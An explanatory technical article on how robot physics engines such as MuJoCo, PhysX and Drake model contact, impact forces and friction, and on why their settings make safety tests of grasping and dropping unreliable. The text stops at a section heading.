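# How faithfully robot physics simulators model contact, deformable objects and damage

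## What a robot simulator computes and what safety tests ask of it

A robot physics simulator computes how a robot and the objects around it would move under motor forces, gravity and contact. Engineers train and test robots in simulation before using real hardware, because simulated collisions damage no hardware and one computer can run thousands of trials in parallel. The controller being tested is called the policy. It is usually a trained neural network that turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into robot actions. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens on the real robot under the same conditions.

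Much now depends on that gap being small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 54 of which train the policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. The older theory of grasping produced proofs that a given grip would hold. Abuelsamen argues that the newer work has replaced this analysis with the simulator and the proof with a score over many simulated attempts.

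When a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf beside a wine glass, an ordinary test of the policy counts a success if the mug ends up standing on the shelf, even if the arm knocks the glass to the floor. Safety testers also want to know how hard the mug hits the shelf or the glass, whether it slips in the gripper on the way up, whether any coffee in it spills, and whether the glass breaks if it tips over.

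### One timestep, in order

Any answers to such questions come from the physics engine, the program within the simulator that computes forces and motion. By default, it treats the mug, the glass, the shelf and each link of the arm as a rigid body, an object whose shape never changes. It advances the simulation in timesteps of typically 1 to 5 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per step, simulating one second of the arm's movement takes 500 repetitions of the same calculation. The *Computation* chapter of the documentation for MuJoCo, a widely used engine, describes this calculation in detail, and the main stages are much the same in other engines.

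The engine first uses the joint angles to work out where every body is, then looks for shapes that touch or overlap. A scene with 40 shapes has 780 possible pairs, so a quick comparison of bounding boxes rules out most of them before a detailed check of the rest. The shapes used in this check are often simpler than the ones on the screen. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a mesh, a surface made of triangles, with its convex hull, the shape a film would take if stretched tightly around it. A mug's hull closes its mouth and fills the gap in its handle. Unless the modeller builds the mug from several convex pieces, no finger can pass through the handle and nothing can fall into the mug, even though the rendered picture shows it open.

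This search produces a list of contact points. A real box standing on a flat surface touches it over an area, but MuJoCo represents that contact with at most four points. At some points, the simulated bodies overlap, although real ones would only touch. The depth of this overlap is called penetration.

Next, the engine turns each contact into a constraint, a condition that the next motion must meet. Under hard contact, the bodies may not overlap, and the contact force is whatever force prevents it. Under soft contact, they may overlap slightly, and the engine pushes them apart over a chosen time or with a chosen stiffness. MuJoCo uses soft contacts. The depth of overlap therefore depends partly on the chosen settings, and Abuelsamen attributes it to the user's choice of compliance rather than to the engine. Friction is also modeled at this step, as a limit on the sideways force that the contact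 can bear.

Then comes the hard part, finding the forces. MuJoCo writes the motion of the whole scene as

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

where M holds the masses and inertias, a is the acceleration, c collects gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ is what the motors and other known sources apply, and f is the set of constraint forces, contact forces among them. J translates between motion at the joints and motion at the contacts. Only a and f are unknown. The engine computes the acceleration that the bodies would have if nothing touched, and an algorithm called the solver then finds the forces that satisfy the constraints. It has to treat connected contacts together, since a push on the mug's rim changes the load under its base. Solvers usually work by repeated approximation, and a user who allows too few iterations gets, as MuJoCo warns for its GPU version, inaccurate or unstable motion.

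Last, the engine updates velocities and positions. In the simplest scheme, the new velocity is the old one plus acceleration times the timestep, and the new position is the old one plus the new velocity times the timestep. Then the next round begins. The contact force times the timestep, summed over the rounds that a contact lasts, is the contact's impulse, which equals the change in momentum it causes.

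Simulations sometimes become numerically unstable. If MuJoCo finds a position, velocity or acceleration that is invalid or extremely large, it resets the scene and raises a warning. A tester who misses the warning may count that trial as an ordinary one.

Of the questions about the mug, the basic step addresses only the impact and the slip. It doesn't simulate coffee, and it treats the glass as rigid, so the glass stays intact however far it falls. To test for spills, the designers have to add a liquid, which needs its own simulation method. To test for breakage, they have to add a damage model, a rule that turns simulated quantities such as force into a score for harm.

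### Four kinds of fidelity

A simulator can have any one of four kinds of fidelity and lack the others, so whether it is "accurate" depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Fidelity of motion means a simulated mug goes where the real mug goes. Fidelity of force means the peak load on the mug is right, and fidelity of events means the mug slips, spills or breaks when the real one does. Fidelity of ranking means the policy that does better on the real robot also scores better in simulation.

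A simulator can easily get an object's motion nearly right and the contact force wrong. Suppose a 0.3-kilogram mug slides into the back panel of the shelf at 0.2 metres a second and stops without rebounding. The impulse is 0.06 newton-seconds however long the stop takes. If the real stop takes one millisecond, the average force is 60 newtons. If a soft contact in the simulator spreads the stop over 20 milliseconds, the average is 3 newtons. The two stops are hard to tell apart on video, and the mug comes to rest in almost the same place. A trajectory comparison would pass the simulator, but a damage model that used its forces would be working with an average force twenty times too low.

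An event such as a slip happens when a quantity crosses a threshold, so a small simulation error changes the outcome only near that threshold. For a gripped object, the threshold depends on the friction coefficient, which is the ratio of the largest sideways force a contact can bear to the force pressing the surfaces together. If two gripper fingers each press with 10 newtons on a mug that weighs about 3 newtons, the mug stays put as long as the coefficient is above 0.15. If the coefficient is 0.17 in the simulator but 0.13 on the real glaze, the simulator wrongly predicts that the mug will stay put, even if it computes every force before the slip correctly. If each finger presses with 40 newtons instead, the mug stays put with either coefficient.

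There is also a limit to how closely a single simulated trial can match a real one. According to MuJoCo's documentation, any numerical difference between two states, however small, becomes significant as the simulation runs, especially with contact, and real physics has the same property. Two real glasses nudged in nearly the same way can land differently. No engine can be expected to reproduce one particular tumble for long after the first collision, so it is fairer to compare how often the glass falls across many trials.

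Ranking policies is in one way the easiest task to get right, because a simulator that computes every impact at a third of its real force will still rank a gentle policy above a rough one. But policies fail in different ways. For example, one may move slowly with a light grip while another moves fast with a firm grip. If the simulated friction is too high, the light grip never drops anything but the fast arm still hits the glass, so the slow policy ranks higher, though it might do worse in a real kitchen. Even a correct ranking gives little information about failure rates, since the better policy might break one glass in a thousand or one in five.

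### The engines and what runs on them

Roboticists use the word "simulator" for several things. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* (Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physics engines from simulation frameworks, which combine an engine with robots, sensors and tasks, and from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with measures of success. LIBERO, for instance, is a benchmark built on the framework robosuite, which runs on the engine MuJoCo. The engine computes the contact forces, but reports of success rates often don't name it.

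Google DeepMind maintains MuJoCo. The original version runs on ordinary processors and is designed to finish each step quickly. Two other versions, MJX and MuJoCo Warp, run many copies of a scene at once on graphics processors (GPUs). MuJoCo Warp is a joint project with NVIDIA and became an official release with version 3.5.0 in February 2026, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026). It reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts, and if a scene produces more than fit, MuJoCo's documentation describes the resulting behaviour as undefined. This matters for simulating accidents, because contacts multiply in events such as a shelf of crockery falling. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* lists MuJoCo Playground, mjlab and Isaac Lab as robot-learning toolkits that build on the simulator.

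PhysX is NVIDIA's physics engine. The simulator Isaac Sim and its companion robot-learning framework, Isaac Lab, both use it. According to Simulately's *Overall Comparison*, so does SAPIEN, a simulator for object manipulation. Bullet is an older open-source engine that most roboticists know through its Python interface, PyBullet. Drake, which began at MIT and which the Toyota Research Institute now leads, combines an engine with tools for designing controllers.

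The two remaining engines each combine several methods. Genesis' *Physics Engine* describes separate solvers for rigid bodies, soft solids and liquids, with couplers that pass forces between them. Newton, an open-source engine built on NVIDIA's Warp, had eight solvers in May 2026. One is the Warp version of MuJoCo. Another, Kamino, handles mechanisms whose links form closed loops, and others handle cloth, soft bodies or granular material such as sand.

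| Engine | What runs on it | What it can represent besides rigid bodies |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, with MJX and MuJoCo Warp | robosuite, MuJoCo Playground, mjlab; Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab by way of Newton | Cloth, soft solids |
| PhysX | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab by default; SAPIEN | Cloth, soft solids, fluids |
| Bullet | PyBullet | Cloth, soft solids |
| Drake | Used directly | Soft solids |
| Genesis | Used directly | Cloth, soft solids, liquids |
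| Newton | Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Cables, cloth, soft solids, granular material |

Popularity is a poor guide to which of these tools is most faithful. Brown and colleagues counted the tools used in published work on moving policies to real robots, and they caution that researchers may favour a tool for its speed or convenience rather than its accuracy.

A simulator's name also no longer identifies the physics engine used. Isaac Sim 6.2.0 includes Newton 1.6.1, which in turn includes MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp 3.12.0, but PhysX remains the default, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes*. Isaac Lab 3.0, which NVIDIA presented in November in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), lets users switch between PhysX and Newton's solvers. They can keep the same robot and scene files, so switching may take only one line of configuration.

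Changing the solver can change the outcome a good deal. Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* says that users will usually have to retune a task when they switch. PhysX merges sideways forces across neighbouring contact points, while MuJoCo Warp treats each point separately, so the same friction coefficient can produce a stronger grip in PhysX. PhysX also suppresses bouncing below about 0.5 metres a second by default. MuJoCo Warp has no such threshold, so a mug that settles on the shelf without bouncing in PhysX may rebound slightly in MuJoCo Warp. In a safety test, these differences can affect whether the mug slips and how it lands.

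In June 2026, before the final release, Isaac Lab's *Physics Backends* rated PhysX stable and Newton beta. At that time, Isaac Lab's *Supported Features* listed cloth and soft bodies on Newton as available only through an experimental route, and other non-rigid features of PhysX as not yet covered.

Published evidence lags behind these developments. In Abuelsamen's collection, no paper before 2025 uses Isaac Sim or Isaac Lab. Among the 2025 papers, three use one of these simulators, while nine use their PhysX-based predecessor, Isaac Gym. Results can differ even with the same engine, since MuJoCo guarantees exactly repeatable results only within a single version on the same computer architecture.

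## How engines compute the force of an impact

Suppose the gripper opens while the mug is still 5 centimetres above the shelf. The 0.3-kilogram mug lands at about 1 metre a second, so the shelf has to deliver an impulse of 0.3 newton-seconds to stop it. That figure hardly varies between engines as long as the mug doesn't bounce. The peak force varies enormously. Depending on the contact model and a few settings, the same landing produces a peak of 30 newtons or of more than 1,000, and a damage model that compares the peak with a breaking strength inherits that whole range. (All the impact forces below leave out the mug's weight, about 3 newtons.)

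### The rule for hard contact

Two rigid bodies push on each other along the direction perpendicular to their surfaces. Engineers call this push the normal force, and for hard contact it has to obey the Signorini condition. The bodies may touch but not overlap, they may push but not pull, and no force acts across a gap. If g is the gap and f the normal force, the condition reads

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g·f = 0

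The last part means that at least one of the two is always zero. While the mug is in the air, g is positive, so f must be zero. Once the mug stands on the shelf, g is zero and f may take any positive value. The equations of motion determine that value.

Mathematicians call an either-or rule of this kind a complementarity condition. A simulator needs it in a form that covers a whole timestep Δt, and Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, write it as

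0 ≤ g/Δt + v⁺ ⊥ f ≥ 0

Here v⁺ is the mug's velocity at the end of the step, positive away from the shelf, and ⊥ means that at least one side is zero. The mug cannot end the step below the surface, and the shelf can push on it only if the mug ends the step exactly at the surface.

### Why engines relax the rule

The Signorini condition is a vertical line at zero gap on a graph of force against gap, so a solver can't work out the force from the position. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy of assuming a spring between the bodies, which tilts the line so that each depth of overlap corresponds to one force.

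Hard contact also leaves the forces ambiguous whenever a body has more contact points than it needs to support it. If the mug stands on four points at the corners of a square, each may carry a quarter of the weight, or two opposite corners may carry all of it. Both answers keep the mug still and satisfy the rule. If the corners rest on springs instead, only one set of forces is possible.

Friction makes contact forces harder to compute. The largest possible friction force at a contact depends on the normal force there, which can depend on friction at other contacts, so the engine has to solve for both together. According to MuJoCo's developers, the standard formulation with friction is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Relaxing this formulation can make the problem convex, so the engine minimises a bowl-shaped function and can't get stuck at a point that isn't the lowest.

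Some users also want to run the calculation backwards and recover forces from a recorded motion. This is impossible with hard contact, because a robot that pushes against a wall without moving has the same motion at 5 newtons as at 50. The recording would differ only if the wall or the robot deformed.

### Hard contact solved step by step

Bullet and PhysX stay closest to the rule. They treat the contacts as a complementarity problem, with one unknown normal force and one either-or condition per contact, and with the equations of motion linking them. For the mug, the equation of motion over one step is

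v⁺ = v + f·Δt/m

where m is its mass and v is −1 metre a second. If the mug is just touching the shelf when the step begins, the shelf has to bring v⁺ to zero, so f = 0.3/Δt. That gives 75 newtons with a 4-millisecond step, 150 newtons with 2 milliseconds and 300 newtons with 1 millisecond.

Unlike most numerical results, the computed peak force of a perfectly rigid impact does not converge as the timestep shrinks. A perfectly rigid mug stops instantly, which requires an infinite force, so each halving of the timestep doubles the computed peak.

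The peak can also depend on when in the step the mug reaches the shelf. Suppose a 2-millisecond step begins with the mug 1 millimetre above the shelf. The condition lets the mug cover that millimetre during the step by moving at 0.5 metres a second, so the engine removes half the speed in this step and half in the next. The peak is then 75 newtons instead of 150, so a one-millimetre difference in the height of the drop can halve it. This happens only in engines that detect contacts slightly before the surfaces meet and keep the g/Δt term for separated bodies. Newton's Kamino solver does both, according to Beker and colleagues.

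Engines of this family add two corrections to the target velocity, one of which accounts for bouncing. The user chooses a restitution coefficient, the fraction of the approach speed that remains after the impact. With a coefficient of 0.5, the shelf stops the mug and sends it back up at half its speed, so the impulse rises to 0.45 newton-seconds and the force over 2 milliseconds rises to 225 newtons.

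The other correction removes overlap between bodies, which occurs because the engine moves them in discrete steps. Removing all the overlap at once can throw objects apart, so Bullet and ODE, an older open-source engine, have an error reduction parameter that sets the fraction to remove in each step. With a value of 0.5, an overlap of 1 millimetre and a 2-millisecond step, the target speed for pushing the mug out is 0.25 metres a second. Giving the mug that speed in one step takes about 38 newtons, a force that would not exist in the real kitchen.

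Bullet and PhysX both commonly find the forces using projected Gauss-Seidel, which calculates the force at one contact at a time, based on the current values of the others. Le Lidec and colleagues tested solvers that work this way on a cube that resisted a sideways pull. The solvers produced sideways forces at the cube's four contact points that stretched the cube but cancelled one another out, so its motion was unaffected. However, a damage model that uses the force at each contact point would treat these forces as real loads.

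### MuJoCo's soft contact

MuJoCo gives up the strict either-or rule. For each contact it computes a reference acceleration, the one a damped spring would give the mug, and then looks for a compromise between that and the acceleration the mug would have if the shelf weren't there. For a single contact point that is pushing, the engine minimises

½·m·(a − a_free)² + ½·D·(a − a_ref)²

where a is the mug's acceleration, a_free its acceleration without the shelf, and a_ref the reference. D sets how much weight the contact gets. MuJoCo computes it as m·d/(1 − d), where d is a number between 0 and 1 called the impedance. The minimum is then at

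a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free

An impedance of 0.95 therefore puts the mug's acceleration 95% of the way from its free-fall value to the reference value. An impedance of exactly 1 would make the contact hard, but MuJoCo caps it at 0.9999 (*Modeling*). With many contacts, the same sum becomes a convex function of all the accelerations in the scene, with one lowest point.

Two more settings shape the spring. The time constant T says how quickly the contact tries to remove an overlap. The damping ratio ζ says how strongly it suppresses bouncing, and at 1 the spring returns to rest as fast as it can without oscillating. If the impedance is constant, the reference acceleration away from the shelf is

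a_ref = 2·ẋ/(d·T) + x/(d·T²·ζ²)

where x is the depth of the overlap and ẋ the speed at which it is growing. By default, T is 0.02 seconds, ζ is 1, and the impedance rises from 0.9 at first touch to 0.95 at a depth of 1 millimetre.

When the mug first touches the shelf, its depth is zero and ẋ is 1 metre per second. The contact slows it at 2/0.02 = 100 metres per second squared, which takes 30 newtons for a 0.3-kilogram mug. This is the peak force, because the force falls as the mug slows. The mug stops after 20 milliseconds, with its base about 7 millimetres inside the shelf, and then drifts back up to the surface.

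In general the peak force is 2·m·v/T, so a shorter time constant T gives a higher peak. By default, MuJoCo keeps T to at least two timesteps, because a stiffer spring could make the simulation unstable. With 2-millisecond steps, the shortest time constant is 4 milliseconds, which gives a peak of 150 newtons. This matches the peak for hard contact because at that setting the spring removes all of the mug's speed in a single step.

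Other engines have adopted the same scheme. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* follows MuJoCo's formulation with a default lower limit of 0.01 seconds on the time constant. A contact at that limit would stop the mug with a peak force of 60 newtons. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* converts Newton's own stiffness and damping settings into a time constant and damping ratio. If either setting is zero or negative, Newton uses MuJoCo's time constant of 0.02 seconds, so a modeller may get the 30-newton peak without choosing it.

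The same three settings determine how deep the mug sits when it is at rest. Setting the mug's acceleration and speed to zero gives

x = a_free·(1 − d)·T²·ζ²

With gravity as a_free, an impedance of 0.95 and the default time constant, the depth is 0.2 millimetres. The formula contains no mass because D is proportional to mass. A 30-kilogram pot would therefore sink as far into the shelf as the mug, whereas on a real elastic surface it would sink a hundred times as far. Genesis World's developers scale their contacts the same way so that light and heavy bodies respond alike.

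Resting depth therefore carries no information about the shelf or the mug, and researchers rarely check it. Abuelsamen found that researchers who report how deep a robot hand sinks into an object don't measure that depth in the physics that produced the motion.

In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers added an experimental option, the discrete integrator, which computes the contact forces and the change in velocity in one operation. It stays stable however stiff the contact is. By default, it replaces any spring too stiff for the timestep with the stiffest one that won't rebound. The acceleration it returns is the change in velocity divided by the timestep, so the same state gives different readings at different timesteps. The developers point out that a real sensor averaging over one timestep would measure the same thing, but a real sensor has a fixed averaging time that a tester can look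 up, while the tester chooses the timestep for speed or stability.

### Drake's compliant contact

Drake's *Compliant Point Contact* gives a law that goes straight from the overlap to the force:

f = k·x·(1 + b·ẋ)

Here k is a stiffness in newtons per metre and b sets how much energy the contact absorbs. If the formula gives a negative number, the force is zero. This force starts at zero and grows as the surfaces press together, whereas MuJoCo's jumps to 30 newtons at the first touch. The stiffness also has the same meaning as a real spring's. Drake combines the stiffnesses of two bodies as k₁·k₂/(k₁ + k₂), the rule for springs in series, so when a mug lands on a sponge, the contact is about as stiff as the sponge.

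Without damping (b = 0), all of the mug's kinetic energy, ½·m·v², goes into the spring as ½·k·x², so the peak force is v·√(k·m). This is about 55 newtons for a stiffness of 10⁴ newtons per metre and 550 newtons for 10⁶. But an undamped spring returns all the energy, so the mug bounces back to the height it fell from.

The factor (1 + b·ẋ), from a 1975 model by Hunt and Crossley, makes the contact force stronger as the objects press together than as they separate. Drake's documentation gives 20 seconds per metre as a typical value for b and limits the rebound speed to 1/b, or 5 centimetres per second for this value. At that speed, the mug would hop about a tenth of a millimetre.

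This damping also raises the peak force. At the moment of contact the factor is 21, so the force builds up much faster than in a plain spring. Solving the equation of motion for the mug gives a peak of about 140 newtons at a stiffness of 10⁴ newtons per metre and 1,390 newtons at 10⁶, two and a half times the undamped values.

A simulation with ordinary timesteps would never show the larger figure. On a plain spring of 10⁶ newtons per metre, the whole contact lasts 1.7 milliseconds, less than one 2-millisecond step. An engine that applies one force per step can return at most the impulse divided by the timestep, which here is about 160 newtons. According to Drake's documentation, typical fixed-step methods become unstable at steps longer than about a tenth of the contact's timescale. Drake's preferred solvers are stable at much longer steps, but that stability doesn't let them capture the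 peak force.

Users who don't know the stiffness can instead specify a penetration allowance, the overlap they will tolerate, and Drake estimates k and b from it. The documentation suggests 1 millimetre for handling household objects and recommends the largest allowance acceptable for the application. If the stiffness were set so that the mug's weight alone produced the allowed overlap, an allowance of 1 millimetre would give a stiffness of about 3,000 newtons per metre and an undamped peak force of 30 newtons. An allowance of 0.1 millimetres would give ten times the stiffness and a peak of 94 newtons. The documentation's advice is sensible for picking and placing, but following it in an impact test means choosing the lowest peak force that still looks right.

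Drake's main solver, a convex method called SAP, originally couldn't use the Hunt–Crossley law. *A Theory of Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023) explains that SAP has its own form of softness built into its mathematics, which rules out both that law and Hertz's classical theory of elastic contact. The later version of that paper, *Irrotational Contact Fields* (Castro, Han and Masterjohn, 2023), derives convex approximations that admit such laws. Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* now recommends the Hunt–Crossley model, on the grounds that it is based on physics and has experimental support.

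#### Pressure instead of a point

Drake's point model represents a contact as a single point and measures the overlap only by its greatest depth, so a mug that lands flat gets the same force as one that lands on its rim if both sink in equally far. Drake's hydroelastic model replaces the point with a patch. It assigns each soft body a pressure field, which is zero at the surface and rises towards the inside. When two bodies overlap, the engine finds the surface within the overlap where their pressures are equal, then adds up the pressure over that surface to get the total force and torque. It applies the same damping factor as the point model, but to the pressure at every spot on the surface. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (2021) adapted the method to fixed timesteps, which made it fast enough to run in real time.

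The user must supply a hydroelastic modulus, which sets how high the pressure can rise. Drake's *Estimation of Hydroelastic Parameters* offers formulas for it that assume small deformations, as Hertz's theory does. For hard materials, though, users choose values far below the real elastic modulus. Steel's is about 2 × 10¹¹ pascals, but Drake's documentation recommends 10⁵ to 10⁷ because those values already look rigid and higher ones make the equations harder to solve. Simulated steel is then at least 20,000 times softer than real steel. Users can also declare a body rigid, but two rigid bodies form no contact patch, so Drake must treat their contact as a point or reject it.

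The contact patch helps simulate grasping, because the way the load spreads over a fingertip determines whether an object twists. The patch's pressures are less useful for predicting a crack. If the modulus is far too low, the bodies sink too far into each other, which makes the patch too large and the pressure on it too small.

### Which laws each formulation keeps

Le Lidec and colleagues sorted the common formulations by the physical laws they satisfy. Besides the Signorini condition, they considered two laws of friction. Coulomb's law limits the sideways force according to the friction coefficient, and under the principle of maximum dissipation, friction opposes sliding as strongly as that limit allows.

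| Formulation | Engines | Signorini condition | Coulomb's law | Maximum dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Yes | No | No |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | No | Yes | Yes |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Mostly research solvers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DART is another open-source engine, and RaiSim is a closed-source engine that researchers have used mainly for legged robots. The table describes the equations, so a "yes" applies to an engine only if its solver gets close to the exact solution.

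MuJoCo and Drake violate the Signorini condition because their convex formulation makes objects lift as they slide. A mug sliding along a shelf sits slightly above it, at a height equal to the friction coefficient times the sliding speed times the timestep. At 0.5 metres a second, with a coefficient of 0.4 and a 2-millisecond timestep, that is 0.4 millimetres. When Le Lidec and colleagues used this formulation to simulate a cube sliding across a plane, the cube began to bounce. A shorter timestep reduces the effect, but *A Theory of Irrotational Contact Fields* showed that some of it remains in SAP, and in the softened formulation behind MuJoCo, however short the timestep.

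The table is little help in the case of a mug that lands straight down, because the hard-contact results of 75, 150 and 300 newtons all satisfy the Signorini condition exactly. The condition constrains whether a force may act, but not how long a real impact takes.

### One landing, nine peak forces

| Contact model | Setting | Peak force | The mug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard contact | 4 ms step | 75 N | Stays on the shelf |
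| Hard contact | 2 ms step | 150 N | Stays on the shelf |
| Hard contact | 1 ms step | 300 N | Stays on the shelf |
| MuJoCo | T = 20 ms (default) | 30 N | Stays on the shelf |
| MuJoCo | T = 4 ms, 2 ms step | 150 N | Stays on the shelf |
| Undamped spring | k = 10⁴ N/m | 55 N | Bounces back to 5 cm |
| Undamped spring | k = 10⁶ N/m | 550 N | Bounces back to 5 cm |
| Drake's law, b = 20 s/m | k = 10⁴ N/m | 140 N | Hops about 0.1 mm |
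| Drake's law, b = 20 s/m | k = 10⁶ N/m | 1,390 N | Hops about 0.1 mm |

The hard-contact rows assume the mug is just touching when the step begins. The spring and Drake rows assume steps short enough to follow the whole impact.

The mug ends up standing on the shelf in every row except those for the two undamped springs, yet the peak force varies by a factor of 46. If a damage model breaks the mug at 100 newtons, the mug survives the drop at a 4-millisecond time step but breaks at 2 milliseconds, even though the mug, the shelf and the policy are the same.

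Some quantities are much safer to use. The mug's speed just before the impact, its momentum of 0.3 newton-seconds and its kinetic energy of 0.15 joules hardly depend on the contact settings, because they describe the mug before it touches anything. Steady forces are also safer. However soft the contact, the shelf must support the resting mug's weight of 3 newtons, and a gripper that squeezes with 10 newtons meets 10 newtons of resistance. The total force is right in these cases, but the simulator may divide it incorrectly among the contact points.

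### What a rigid model leaves out

Contact models in robotics reproduce the effects of contact without simulating their physical causes. Beker and colleagues explain that a contact force arises from atoms repelling each other and from tiny surface bumps that deform and interlock, which nobody can compute at the scale of a robot. Most of the omitted detail doesn't matter for motion, but it often matters for damage.

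When a real mug lands, part of its energy travels through the walls as vibration, and the load may be greatest where the handle joins the wall, far from the point of impact. A mug simulated as a rigid body can't vibrate, so the energy it loses disappears at the contact.

A rigid mug also cannot deform where it touches the shelf. A crack starts where the force on a small area is too great, but a rigid-body engine with point contacts does not model the contact area. It gives the same result whether 150 newtons press on 1 square millimetre, an average pressure of 150 megapascals, or on 1 square centimetre, an average of 1.5 megapascals.

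Engines also simplify bouncing. Real hard objects keep a smaller share of their speed in fast impacts than in slow ones, but a fixed restitution coefficient returns the same share at any speed. The Hunt–Crossley law reproduces the real trend. With b at 20 seconds per metre, the mug keeps 5% of its speed after landing at 1 metre a second and about 60% after landing at 5 centimetres a second. PhysX's default threshold reverses the trend by removing the bounce from slow impacts and leaving it in fast ones.

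Most engines also keep no record of a contact once it ends. When a gripper presses into a sponge, pulls back quickly and presses again, the sponge hasn't recovered its shape, so the second press meets less resistance. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that their model assumes every object has recovered before the next contact.

### Is soft contact more realistic?

MuJoCo's developers argue that modeling contact as soft can make a simulation more realistic than modeling it as hard. They regard hard contact as itself an approximation, because all real materials yield a little and designers often make robots soft where they touch things.

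The argument for letting simulated objects overlap is convincing for a rubber fingertip on a mug, because some overlap represents real compression of the rubber and a model without it would be worse. For a ceramic mug on a wooden shelf, the default settings let the mug sink 7 millimetres into the shelf and take 20 milliseconds to stop it. Both amounts are unrealistic, and neither the mug nor the shelf could compress that far without damage.

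A more serious problem is how the force scales with mass. MuJoCo adjusts the stiffness of a contact to the mass of the object that lands, whereas a real spring's stiffness depends on its material. MuJoCo's peak force is 2·m·v/T, so it doubles when the mass doubles. On a spring of fixed stiffness, damped by Drake's law or not at all, doubling the mass multiplies the peak by only √2, or about 1.4. Suppose a tester measures the peak for an empty mug on such a surface and adjusts the time constant until the simulation matches. If coffee then doubles the mug's mass to 0.6 kilograms, the simulated peak at the same speed will be about 40% too high.

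By default, MuJoCo also averages the time constants of the two surfaces in contact, which is not how springs combine. If a sponge has a time constant of 100 milliseconds and a mug has one of 4 milliseconds, the contact between them has a time constant of 52 milliseconds. This makes the contact much stiffer than the sponge alone, although in reality nearly all the deformation would occur in the sponge.

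Le Lidec and colleagues similarly criticize MuJoCo for deriving the softness of a contact from the inertia of the bodies, for which they see no physical justification. They see it as a numerical device that makes the problem easier to solve and its solution unique but somewhat reduces accuracy. They consider Drake's way of setting the softness more physical. Beker and colleagues are milder about how engines correct overlap in general, calling it an engineering design choice made for practical reasons. Both groups say the simulated softness doesn't come from the material, though neither disputes that materials deform.

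A modeller can set the stiffness of a contact in MuJoCo to match a real object, within limits. MuJoCo accepts a stiffness and a damping value directly in place of a time constant, and its developers recommend this format for system identification. The stiffness is per unit of mass, so the modeller has to change it for each object. The stiffness that can be simulated also depends on the timestep. For a 0.3-kilogram mug, the shortest time constant that MuJoCo allows by default at a 2-millisecond step corresponds to a spring of about 19,000 newtons per metre. Under the same rule, a spring of 10⁶ newtons per metre would need steps of about 0.27 milliseconds, and so about seven times as many of them.

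## Friction, slip and dropped objects

A gripper carrying a mug to a shelf presses on it from the sides, so friction alone supports the mug's weight. Physics engines describe this friction with a coefficient, but they apply it in different ways, so with the same coefficient the gripper can hold the mug in one engine and drop it in another.

### Coulomb's law and the friction cone

Coulomb's law limits the friction force at a contact to a fixed multiple of the normal force:

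‖f_t‖ ≤ μ·f_n

Here f_t is the friction force, which acts along the surface, f_n is the normal force and μ is the friction coefficient. The combinations of friction and normal force that obey this law form a cone around the perpendicular to the surface, called the friction cone. With a coefficient of 0.5, the cone's sides lean 27 degrees from the perpendicular, and a flat object would stay put on a slope of up to 27 degrees.

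The law sets only an upper limit on friction. Up to that limit, friction takes whatever value prevents sliding. For the mug standing on the shelf with a coefficient of 0.4, the limit is about 1.2 newtons. A sideways push of 1 newton produces 1 newton of friction, and the mug stays still. A push of 2 newtons exceeds the limit, so the mug accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

Once the mug slides, maximum dissipation requires friction to point directly against the motion at full strength:

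f_t = −μ·f_n·v_t/‖v_t‖

where v_t is the sliding velocity. Beker and colleagues combine sticking and sliding in one either-or condition of the same kind as the rule for hard contact:

0 ≤ μ·f_n − ‖f_t‖ ⊥ ‖v_t‖ ≥ 0

Either the sliding speed is zero or friction has reached its limit.

### When a grasp holds

Two fingers that each press with force N can together support up to 2·μ·N. The mug therefore stays in the gripper if

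μ > W/(2·N)

where W is its weight, so the coefficient must exceed the weight divided by the total grip force. If the arm accelerates upwards, the fingers also have to supply the force for that acceleration, and the required coefficient rises. The table gives the minimum for the 0.3-kilogram mug, empty or with 0.3 kilograms of coffee.

| Situation | Minimum μ, 10 N per finger | Minimum μ, 40 N per finger |
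|---|---|---|
| Empty, held still | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty, accelerating upwards at 5 m/s² | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Full, held still | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Full, accelerating upwards at 5 m/s² | 0.44 | 0.11 |

With the light grip of 10 newtons per finger, the simulated gripper holds the empty mug indefinitely if the friction coefficient is set to 0.17 instead of the real 0.13, as in the earlier example. The real mug slides down with an initial acceleration of about 1.1 metres per second squared and moves 5 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. With the strong grip, the mug stays in place at either value in all four situations, so a tester would not notice the error.

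By the same arithmetic, a simulator with a constant friction coefficient can get failure rates wrong. Suppose the real coefficient varies from one grasp to the next, following a bell curve with an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The light grip then drops the empty mug about once in eight attempts. In simulation, the mug never drops if the coefficient is fixed at 0.17 and drops every time if it is fixed at 0.14.

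MuJoCo's modeling guide recommends preventing slip by making sure that the maximum grip force times the friction coefficient is well above the object's weight, or else by raising the coefficient. This is good advice for getting a task to work, but in a drop test, raising the coefficient for convenience gives the simulated grasp a safety margin that the real one may lack.

Even a carefully measured friction coefficient may not take effect in the simulation. Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, but simulators usually store a value for each object and combine the two. MuJoCo uses the larger value unless one object has priority. If the finger pads have a coefficient of 1, lowering the mug's from 0.5 to 0.13 to imitate a wet glaze changes nothing, because the contact still uses 1. The tester has to give the mug priority or set the coefficient for that pair directly.

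### A pyramid in place of the cone

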